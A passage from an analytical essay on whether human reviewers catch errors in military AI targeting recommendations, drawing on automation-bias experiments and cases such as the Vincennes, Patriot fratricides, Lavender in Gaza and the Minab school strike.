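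The study also gives two different sets of overall switching rates. Its summary statistics list 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for cadets, while its discussion of results lists 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. The cadets' rate is lower in both sets, but small differences between individual figures deserve little weight.

The cadets' detection rate is lower than the 0.92 or so obtained by subtracting 8.3 per cent from 100, because the 8.3 per cent counts only cadets who switched to the AI's wrong answer. Suppose that the AI gives wrong advice in 100 rounds and that cadets' first answers are right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice. In 77 rounds the AI contradicts a correct answer, and the cadets give way in about 8 of them. In the other 23 rounds, the cadet has already made the same mistake as the AI. If these cadets keep their answers, they are also wrong but don't count as switching.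 The total would be 31 wrong answers out of 100, nearly four times the 8.3 per cent figure, and the detection rate would be 0.69.

Even 0.69 would not be a detection rate for a targeting cell. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer who approves nominations usually sees the machine's answer first. A cadet who has just said "friendly" has a reason to look again when the AI says "enemy", but an officer who starts with "enemy" on the screen may never form a separate view. The wrong advice in the experiment also included calling enemy aircraft friendly, which would have led a cadet who followed it to spare a target rather than attack the wrong one. The detection rate for wrong attacks alone could be higher or lower than the rate for both kinds of mistake combined.

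Finally, the experiment could measure only commission errors, in which people accept a wrong label from the software. It could not measure how often people miss something the software fails to flag, because participants always saw an aircraft and were always asked about it. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong labels might be no better than anyone else at noticing a hospital that the software has not flagged.

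### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely explanation for the difference, though they say they cannot prove what caused it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences, and the cadets also go through basic military training. Kahn and colleagues take the optimistic view that people with enough training and practice can use military AI safely and effectively.

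Some of their own results count against the idea that AI education protects people. The cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 compared with 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1). But in rounds with wrong advice, a person's score on that index did not predict whether they followed the advice. If learning about AI protected people, those who knew more should have made fewer of these mistakes. The earlier survey suggests that the benefit may appear only at high levels of knowledge, and the analysis was not designed to detect that pattern.

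The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. This gave them a sounder basis for disagreeing with the AI, and might explain their advantage even if they had no special attitude to machines. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, because someone who is guessing can get four right by luck. The adjustment therefore probably didn't remove all of the difference in skill.

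The two groups also differed in who took part and when. The cadets were volunteers from West Point, a selective American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI chatbots and seen them make things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in years matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology. Such knowledge may affect whether people believe an AI, though, even if it does not help them recognise a wing shape.

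The cadets' result is still good evidence that a survey of the public can overstate how readily future officers follow wrong advice. It is much weaker evidence that military training produced the improvement, and it can't show how experienced operators would perform. Most cadets in their early twenties have never run a targeting cell, let alone one under fire. A sergeant with ten years at a radar screen may spot errors that a cadet would miss, or may have stopped looking for them because the radar is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and members of other services.

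Surveys of attitudes can't fill that gap. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets about AI and future war, and Lushenko later ran a survey experiment in the U.S. military on trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military respondents trust AI in principle but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. The West Point cadets gave similar answers. They were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans. These opinions are sensible, but beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the aircraft task.

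### Civilians deciding whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference than the aircraft experiments did. Civilians played the operator of an armed drone. They were first shown pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike, and told that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. They then saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which kind it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

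When the robot disagreed, participants in the first experiment (135 people, mostly students) reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, with 423 Americans recruited online, participants reversed their identification in 67 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Results were similar whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and whether it looked like a person or a box with cameras.

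Most participants would change a decision about killing because of a machine's guess, even though they were told at the start that the machine could be wrong. But they held on to answers they felt confident about, reversed more often when their first answer had been wrong, and were more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". That reluctance would help protect civilians if it held in combat.

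However, participants in the drone task could check the robot's advice only against a faint memory of a symbol that had disappeared. On average, they also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, so their deference was understandable, though mistaken. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, and even the public followed wrong advice in less than a fifth of cases. But the experiments differed in many other ways. For example, the robot in the drone task argued back, and in some versions thanked people for changing their minds. So it is unclear how much of the gap comes from having something to check. The gap is still consistent with the earlier example of the suspected courier, where the officer had no independent evidence to check.

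Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to resemble real military procedures and did not consider it particularly stressful. They want others to test people with military or police experience. Their results support the idea that the mechanism can persist after people are reminded of grave consequences. The results do not provide an estimate for a trained drone crew with live video and time to look again.

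### How combat differs from the experiments

The table shows how each difference between a wartime targeting cell and the civilian experiments probably affects the reviewer's ability to catch a machine's errors.

| Condition in combat | Probable effect on review | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and selection | Better, by an unknown amount | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but trained pilots and radiologists still erred |
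| Time pressure | Worse | Less time for checks, and more switching in harder aircraft rounds |
| Fatigue | Probably worse | Tired people became surer of their false alarms |
| Fear | Unknown | The experiments put nobody in danger |
| Higher stakes | Unknown | People may take more care, but many deferred in the drone task |
| A deceiving enemy | Worse, unless the reviewer has independent information | Mostly reasoning, since decoys can fool people and machines alike |
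| Rank and teamwork | Unknown | Pairs of students did no better than single students in a flight simulator |
| Rare machine errors | Worse | Visual search experiments and research on highly accurate aids |
| Little feedback on mistakes | Unknown | Findings point both ways |

Armed forces can select their reviewers, and a survey of the public can't reproduce that selection. People seem to differ a good deal in how easily a machine misleads them. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* even linked the difference to a gene, using a simulated task in which people chose which enemy targets to engage. Findings about single genes often fail to replicate, but an army could select reviewers without one, by giving candidates a set of target nominations with known errors and keeping the people who catch them. Operators who haven't been tested this way were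 selected for other things, such as fitness or exam results.

Horowitz and Kahn treat the link between time pressure and automation bias as well established. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not be the cause. Military researchers have long worried about this link. In 2004, Mary Cummings wrote about automation bias in time-critical systems in connection with work on redirecting missiles in flight. Time pressure also limits reviewers who have no automation bias, because seven seconds is too short to call a patrol.

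The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which people searched for undersea threats, with and without software that pointed out possible targets. With the software, participants detected threats as well when tired as when alert, and relied on it about as much. But when tired, they grew more confident in their false alarms. In a targeting cell, a tired officer might mistake a harmless object for a launcher and be sure of it. Such an officer is less likely to ask for a second look, which is most dangerous when the machine has made the same mistake.

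Danger is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to attack. Fear might help an officer concentrate, or it might lead them to mistake harmless vehicles for threats. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people more likely to trust machines and treat them as teammates, but their experiments did not test this.

High stakes could also improve or worsen an officer's decisions. According to Horowitz and Kahn, research on algorithm aversion shows that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as decisions grow more serious. That caution would help an officer catch wrong nominations but also lead to more wrongful refusals. Findings about accountability also conflict. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier's experiment, but *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites flight-simulator research in which responsibility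 for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias.

The largest difference between civilian settings and combat may be the enemy. Unlike a tumour, an opposing army can learn what the software looks for and build decoys to match, or park a real launcher where the software is likely to classify it as a bus. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong at random, so many of the errors fell in cases that people could judge for themselves. An enemy will try to cause errors in cases that people can't judge. Military analysts know that someone is trying to deceive them, which students in a flight simulator had no reason to suspect. That suspicion helps if it leads them to check another source of information, but it helps little if they can only look more closely at the same image.

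Militaries review targets in teams, but a team doesn't necessarily catch more errors than one person. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than single students, and they didn't face the added difficulty of rank. Suppose the software flags a building as a target and a colonel remarks that it looks right. A captain who disagrees now has to contradict a superior as well as the software. Since people in the aircraft experiment deferred to a trained human at least as readily as to an AI, the colonel's remark could easily mislead the captain more than the software's confidence score. But a sergeant who drove past the building yesterday could give the team independent information that a lone reviewer lacks, provided the sergeant feels free to speak.

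Experiments usually include many more machine errors than a good system would make, because researchers need enough errors to count. The machine failed in 12 per cent of events in Skitka's flight simulator and gave wrong recommendations in 20 per cent of the later trials of the simulated targeting task. It was wrong on 30 per cent of the mammograms after the first ten, and about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments. Some military software may be that bad, since Maven reportedly got about 40 per cent of objects wrong in tests as of 2024. But if a military system is right 99 times in 100, the people reviewing its output will probably be less alert than those in civilian experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

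Some of the experiments resemble war in their lack of feedback. Officers often never learn whether a target was what they thought it was, and Holbrook's participants never learned whether they had been right either. They kept following a robot that was guessing, perhaps because nothing showed them that it was. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people playing a naval commander used software to help them search sonar images for mines, and they also got no feedback after practice. Missing feedback makes it hard to discover where a machine is weak. But in the visual search experiments, people became even more reluctant to report rare items when they were told after every trial whether they had been right. Frequent confirmation that the machine was correct could therefore make an officer less watchful, so going without it might have some benefit.

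More rows in the table point to worse review than to better, but counting them does not give a net effect, because training might outweigh all the other factors in one unit and hardly matter in another. A ship's crew that drills daily against decoys, and whose instructors tell them afterwards what they missed, could well do better than any group in the civilian experiments, while a tired reserve unit with a new system and a long queue could do worse than the students.

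### When a rough estimate is good enough

A commander does not always need to know which of these a unit resembles. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers would let 65 of them through at the detection rate of Skitka's students, about 0.35, and 31 at the 0.69 calculated for the cadets. Real units could fall outside this range, so a cautious commander might consider anything from 10 to 90 missed errors.

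If the targets are abandoned vehicles in an empty desert and a mistake only wastes a missile, even 90 mistakes may be tolerable, and how well civilian findings transfer hardly matters. If the targets are flats in a city, 10 mistakes may be far too many. Even a favourable transfer wouldn't make that arrangement acceptable, and the commander needs a better machine or tighter limits on what it may nominate. Most decisions fall between these cases, where a detection rate of 0.4 would be unacceptable and 0.9 would be fine. A commander can't learn which of those rates a unit has from civilian experiments or from the fact that its officers are trained.

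## What military operations show about human approval

Civilian experiments can't show how often people approving military attacks catch mistakes. Records of real operations might, but armed forces don't publish a detection rate. They have published a few inquiries into disasters, and most of what is known about newer AI systems comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. These accounts can still show what the people approving an attack knew, how long they had to decide, and where the mistake began.

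### The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded from the ship's data tapes that Aegis had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, but the crew had told their captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was descending towards them.

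Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, with one of its guns out of action. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and it didn't answer radio warnings. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend.

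The crew first misidentified the airliner. An operator querying its transponder, a device that answers with a code, picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced an F-14. The code appeared only once and may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and the aim did not follow the airliner automatically. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

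The false reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. They came mainly from a sailor whose own display would have shown the altitude rising. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who were sure an attacker was closing in rejected data that didn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same numbers on his console but didn't look at them. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers depended on what these men told him because the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time.

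Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since a silent, unidentified aircraft approaching the ship would have looked hostile anyway. Both thought Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told. No one faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but the Navy planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

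The crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data that should have made them doubt their own conclusion about the aircraft, and they believed a transponder reading that probably belonged to another one. Crowe pointed out in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgment. The crew therefore did not reject a recommendation to hold fire, although people often cite the case as one in which a crew overruled a correct machine. Crowe's review also contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

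Aegis might not have done better alone. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets criteria people have set, and a fast aircraft heading straight for the ship without answering warnings might have met them. Other people did judge the aircraft correctly. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides later wrote that he had already dismissed it as a threat.

Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and had left its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Several crew members sincerely remembered a descent, and without the tapes their memory could easily have become the official account.

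### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three aircrew (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*). This time the system made the first mistake by classifying one aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the other as a ballistic missile, according to a public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon.

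The crews had little information they could use to contradict it. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemies performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. A British inquiry into the loss of the British Tornado fighter found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

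The Army had trained its operators to trust the software and run it largely on automatic, which the Defense Science Board considered suitable for heavy missile attacks. Iraq mounted no such attacks. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. Largely automatic operation was poorly suited to these conditions. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

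The same style may have helped against the missiles. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, probably destroyed every one, and prevented any loss of life from them. A crew that paused over each track to rule out a friendly aircraft might have spared the two fighters but let a missile through. That risk belongs in the comparison, although nobody can say how large it was.

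The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in that war, which matches a count of two aircraft and nine missiles (2 out of 11). This figure counts only the occasions on which a battery fired, so it is not a failure rate for human approval. To calculate a detection rate, we would also need to know how often the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and the crews might have dismissed hundreds of false tracks or none.

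### Why the Army and Navy lessons differ

Aegis has much the same range of modes as Patriot, from manual identification to automatic firing. Kahn and colleagues compared them because, with such similar systems, differences in crew behavior would come mostly from the two services rather than the machines.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the normal way to fight with Patriot. The Navy assigned several qualified officers and enlisted sailors to identify each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the electronic identification equipment might not be working and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a doubtful contact. Kahn and colleagues conclude that these organisational choices strongly influence how much people defer to a machine, and that neither approach rules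 out disaster.

That conclusion is sound, but preferring human decisions doesn't mean preferring to hold fire. The Navy manual goes on to say that if time is short and the right response does not come, sailors must assume that the contact is an enemy. A sailor who followed this advice would distrust the equipment and still fire. The advice was still in the manual three years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

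The two accidents also can't show which service had the safer method, because they happened 15 years apart in very different airspace, and no one has counted how many engagements each service got right. They are more useful for showing that "more human control" is too vague to be a remedy. It was good advice for the Patriot crews, who had left identification to the software. On the Vincennes, people were already identifying aircraft, and it would have helped instead if one of them had read a number off a screen.

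### Lavender, Gospel and the orders in Gaza

The Israeli army has used at least two systems in Gaza that recommend what or whom to attack. Gospel mainly recommends buildings, and the army described it in 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. Lavender recommends people. The April 2024 report of 20-second reviews, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They also said that Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 10 per cent of them wrong, and then authorised wide use of the list.

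The army denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that the law allowed an attack.

Both accounts accept that the database exists and that people approved the strikes, but they conflict over what the database did and how carefully anyone checked its output. Logs of approval times would resolve much of the dispute over checking, but the army hasn't released any. The 20 seconds, the 10 per cent and the total of 37,000 names all come from unnamed officers. Detailed and consistent testimony from six people is evidence, but it can't show how long a typical review took across a whole army, or whether some targets went through a slower check later. Others have since left out these limits. Anna Hehir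 (2026), for example, states as fact in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each strike.

Later reporting focused more on what commanders had ordered. In December 2024 the New York Times, using military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could often strike only when they expected to harm no civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that they were lawful. This evidence is firmer than the evidence about the 20 seconds because it rests partly on military records and the army acknowledged the change.

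If the Times is right, many civilians may have died in strikes where neither the software nor the reviewer made a mistake by the army's standards. An officer might correctly confirm that a man is a junior fighter and that 15 of his relatives are at home with him. Under a limit of 20, the officer could approve the strike, and a slower, more careful review would lead to the same decision. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said at the September 2026 congressional hearing covered by Military Times that when commanders decide a given level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is working within a framework that people defined.

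The length of the review still matters, because a 20-second review would let through people whom the list had wrongly marked. Longer reviews would help prevent mistakes of this kind, but only a change in the orders would protect the relatives of someone the army had identified correctly.

### Maven and the speed of the war with Iran

American commanders used the Maven Smart System to prepare for the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, which Palantir makes, draws on more than 150 kinds of data input, according to the Los Angeles Times. War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and helped to generate and prioritise targets.

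Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State group. The Pentagon cited 13,000 in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic. At that scale, even a low error rate means many wrong attacks.

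War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, but this figure is a poor guide to how long anyone looked at a given target. It assumes that staff made decisions one at a time and started only when the war began. Staff had prepared targets in the preceding days, and many people could work on different targets at the same time. They may have spent hours on one target and hardly any time on another taken from an old list.

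### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds on the first day. Death tolls differ by source. The Los Angeles Times, publishing a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In March, Iranian claims ran as high as 180. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist that month who said nobody outside the regime had confirmed a figure.

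#### What the inquiries have found

That month the Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike, to investigate it. A preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. ARY News also states that the Pentagon accepted responsibility, but the Los Angeles Times reported in September that the United States had still not done so publicly.

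The full report remains unpublished. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not stated the causes, according to 72news.ru.

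In a non-binding report, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

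#### What the reviewers could have known

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, a wall divided it from the base and it had its own entrances. It operated openly and, according to Military Times, had a website and was active on social media. But the records still carried the site's old classification. The site was entered into Maven under that classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

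According to the Los Angeles Times, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, staff who develop targets, lawyers, commanders and launch crews are normally involved between a list like that and a missile launch. So people were involved in the Minab strike, but they worked from the same false record, and those who approved the strike apparently didn't have, or didn't use, the information that would have shown it was false. The administration had also demanded an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets.

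The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose work includes mapping where civilians live and how many are likely to be present, never saw the target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut about 90 per cent of the staff across a number of these teams, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials also decided not to involve the team in planning. Its reviews were voluntary but had become routine, and the officials who described the inquiry didn't know whether a review would have been enough to raise doubts. A specialist looking for schools near a naval base would at least have sought information that the target list didn't provide.

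#### What part AI played

The school was falsely classified as a military site because people had failed to correct a years-old record, and the evidence doesn't show that AI picked it out as one. Software may have influenced the school's place on the first day's target list, since much of the work of preparing such lists went through Maven, but no published account explains how. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI to identify the school, and the Pentagon has not published an answer.

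Officials told Bloomberg that the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag outdated information had relied too much on its AI. Hindustan Times reported this as a finding that the United States had "relied heavily on artificial intelligence" in preparing the strike, which goes further than Bloomberg's account. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

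Both could be true, since the software may have worked as designed while the staff assumed it did something else. This would be an omission error, because the staff expected a warning, saw none and carried on. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some.

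It is hard to say whether AI made the strike more likely. An analyst had noted changes at the site as early as 2019, years before Maven became central to American targeting, and the main database still went uncorrected. The strike might therefore have killed the same children even if the process had been slower. But slower preparation would have given somebody more chances to look at a recent photograph. The public evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that AI contributed indirectly, by speeding up the process and giving some staff a false idea of what had already been checked.

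### When people held fire

The best-known case of a person correcting a military machine occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

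Petrov was in a better position than most reviewers. He had a second source, he understood the system's weaknesses, and the machine's claim was strange enough that general knowledge gave him reason to doubt it. An officer reviewing the nomination of one more rocket launcher in a district full of them has no comparable grounds for doubt. But Petrov's decision shows that a trained officer under great pressure can refuse to believe a machine, so automation bias is not inevitable.

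The September hearing in Washington opened with a smaller case, which Military Times recounts. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in the eyes of one of them and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were shooting to celebrate their brother's wedding.

No machine was involved in Ellison's case, though software trained to find armed men might well have marked the car as a target. Ellison could also see the man's face, which an officer reviewing target nominations in a headquarters rarely can. His story is therefore good evidence for the judgment of people on the spot but weak evidence for approval at a distance.

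Stories of soldiers who saw panic in a face and held fire can mislead, because those who were wrong may not have lived to testify. An inquiry that punishes one kind of mistake can also make the opposite kind more likely. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired at the jet. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Those rules were in force 14 months later, when Rogers, commanding the Vincennes, had to decide whether to fire on Flight 655.

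### A mistaken shooting and the lesson its commander drew

Human judgment can also fail when the information is good by ordinary standards. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

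Ramos accepted responsibility at once. He thinks an AI system that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he argues that a machine should only inform such a decision. He writes that weapons that choose their own targets may work over open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little clutter. In close combat on the ground, however, an enemy hides among civilians, and a child crouching by the road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He believes that working out which takes judgment that more data and computing power won't supply.

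His own case supports the first half of this claim better than the second. On that ridge, it was the person who needed checking. The three reports agreed, but they may not have been independent, since snipers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to see an enemy in any movement. Something similar happened on the Vincennes. A machine tracking the position of every friendly soldier could have contradicted all three reports.

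The claim that a machine could never make the final decision well in close combat needs other support, and Ramos offers an argument about what computers can't do. Santoro's reply about the white van, that engineers can in principle build any reliable cue into a model, applies here too. Ramos's position is stronger as a description of present systems than as a permanent limit. It would also give the human in the loop a different job from the one officials usually describe, because the person would make the decision and the machine would look for reasons to doubt it.

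### Why the record can't give a failure rate

Armed forces keep secret how many wrong nominations reach their reviewers, if they know the number. Suppose that the school in Minab was the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000. The public record would be the same whether the reviewers had received only that error and missed it, a detection rate of zero, or had received 100 errors and removed 99 of them, a detection rate of 99%.

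As with civilian accidents, the errors that people catch seldom become public. Petrov's decision became widely known only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The failures that become public are also unrepresentative, because governments and journalists can't easily ignore the loss of an airliner, an allied pilot or a school full of children, while a strike on the wrong farmhouse may never lead to an inquiry.

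Investigators may also be unable to tell which mistaken strikes involved AI. According to Hehir, when people pressed the Pentagon about reported AI-enabled strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Hehir campaigns for binding rules on AI-enabled weapons, and her article doesn't reproduce the reply. If her account is right, investigators could not separate the strikes that used AI from those that didn't, even with a complete list of that year's mistaken strikes.

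The Pentagon has been losing some of its means of finding out who died in its strikes. In May 2026, its inspector general reported on how the department was carrying out its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. According to Military Times, the report found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The report covered civilian harm in general rather than AI. But without the people and data to establish who died in a strike, nobody can investigate whether the software or the reviewer was at fault.

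At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards how a complex AI system arrived at a recommendation. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch testified that information about military AI had often come from reporters and whistleblowers rather than governments. All three were giving expert opinions, and none offered a measured error rate.

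Chapa's point matters because investigators have sometimes been able to reconstruct how a human mistake happened. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, a review established what the analysts had seen and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon then built up the civilian-harm teams that it later cut. A review of an AI-assisted strike would need the same information about the analysts, plus a record of what the software showed them.

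Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. This would help, but the reports would still cover only attacks that went ahead and that the military admits harmed civilians. They could show that reviewers missed 12 errors in a year, but not whether those reviewers caught 10 others or 10,000. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to also check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Those checks would still leave out the nominations that officers refused, unless the unit had kept a record of them and someone went back to find out what was there.

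## Designing and testing human oversight of a military AI system

A unit cannot predict from civilian experiments or the military record how many errors its own reviewers will catch, so it has to measure that itself. Before it does, it can organise the review to give them a fair chance of catching errors. Some of the usual ways to do this have better evidence than others, and most of the evidence comes from studies of civilians.

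### Which errors to catch, and what to check them against

The unit should first list the errors the reviewer is meant to catch. In a cell that reviews nominations of rocket launchers, these might include lorries that the software mistakes for launchers, sites whose use has changed, and nearby civilians whom the software has not marked. Software is better suited to catching some errors. For example, a program can block any nomination whose latest image is more than 30 days old, and it is equally reliable at any hour. Before the Minab strike, some staff assumed that Maven made a check like this. A list showing who or what was responsible for catching each error might have revealed the gap.

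*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted to understand their role and responsibilities clearly. The workshops explored what reviewers need, so they don't show that a clear role leads people to catch more errors.

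For each error on the list, the reviewer needs evidence that would look different if the machine were wrong, such as a recent photograph of a site whose use may have changed. A second AI model is a poor substitute for such evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams that answered questions with help from two AIs. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time overall, but more than 10 per cent of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Models trained on similar images may well make the same mistakes, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

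War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a "live red team" that tests each target nomination against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could raise objections that a busy officer would miss. But the red team would need data that the targeting system doesn't use, and officers would have to learn that a nomination can be unsound even if the red team finds nothing wrong with it.

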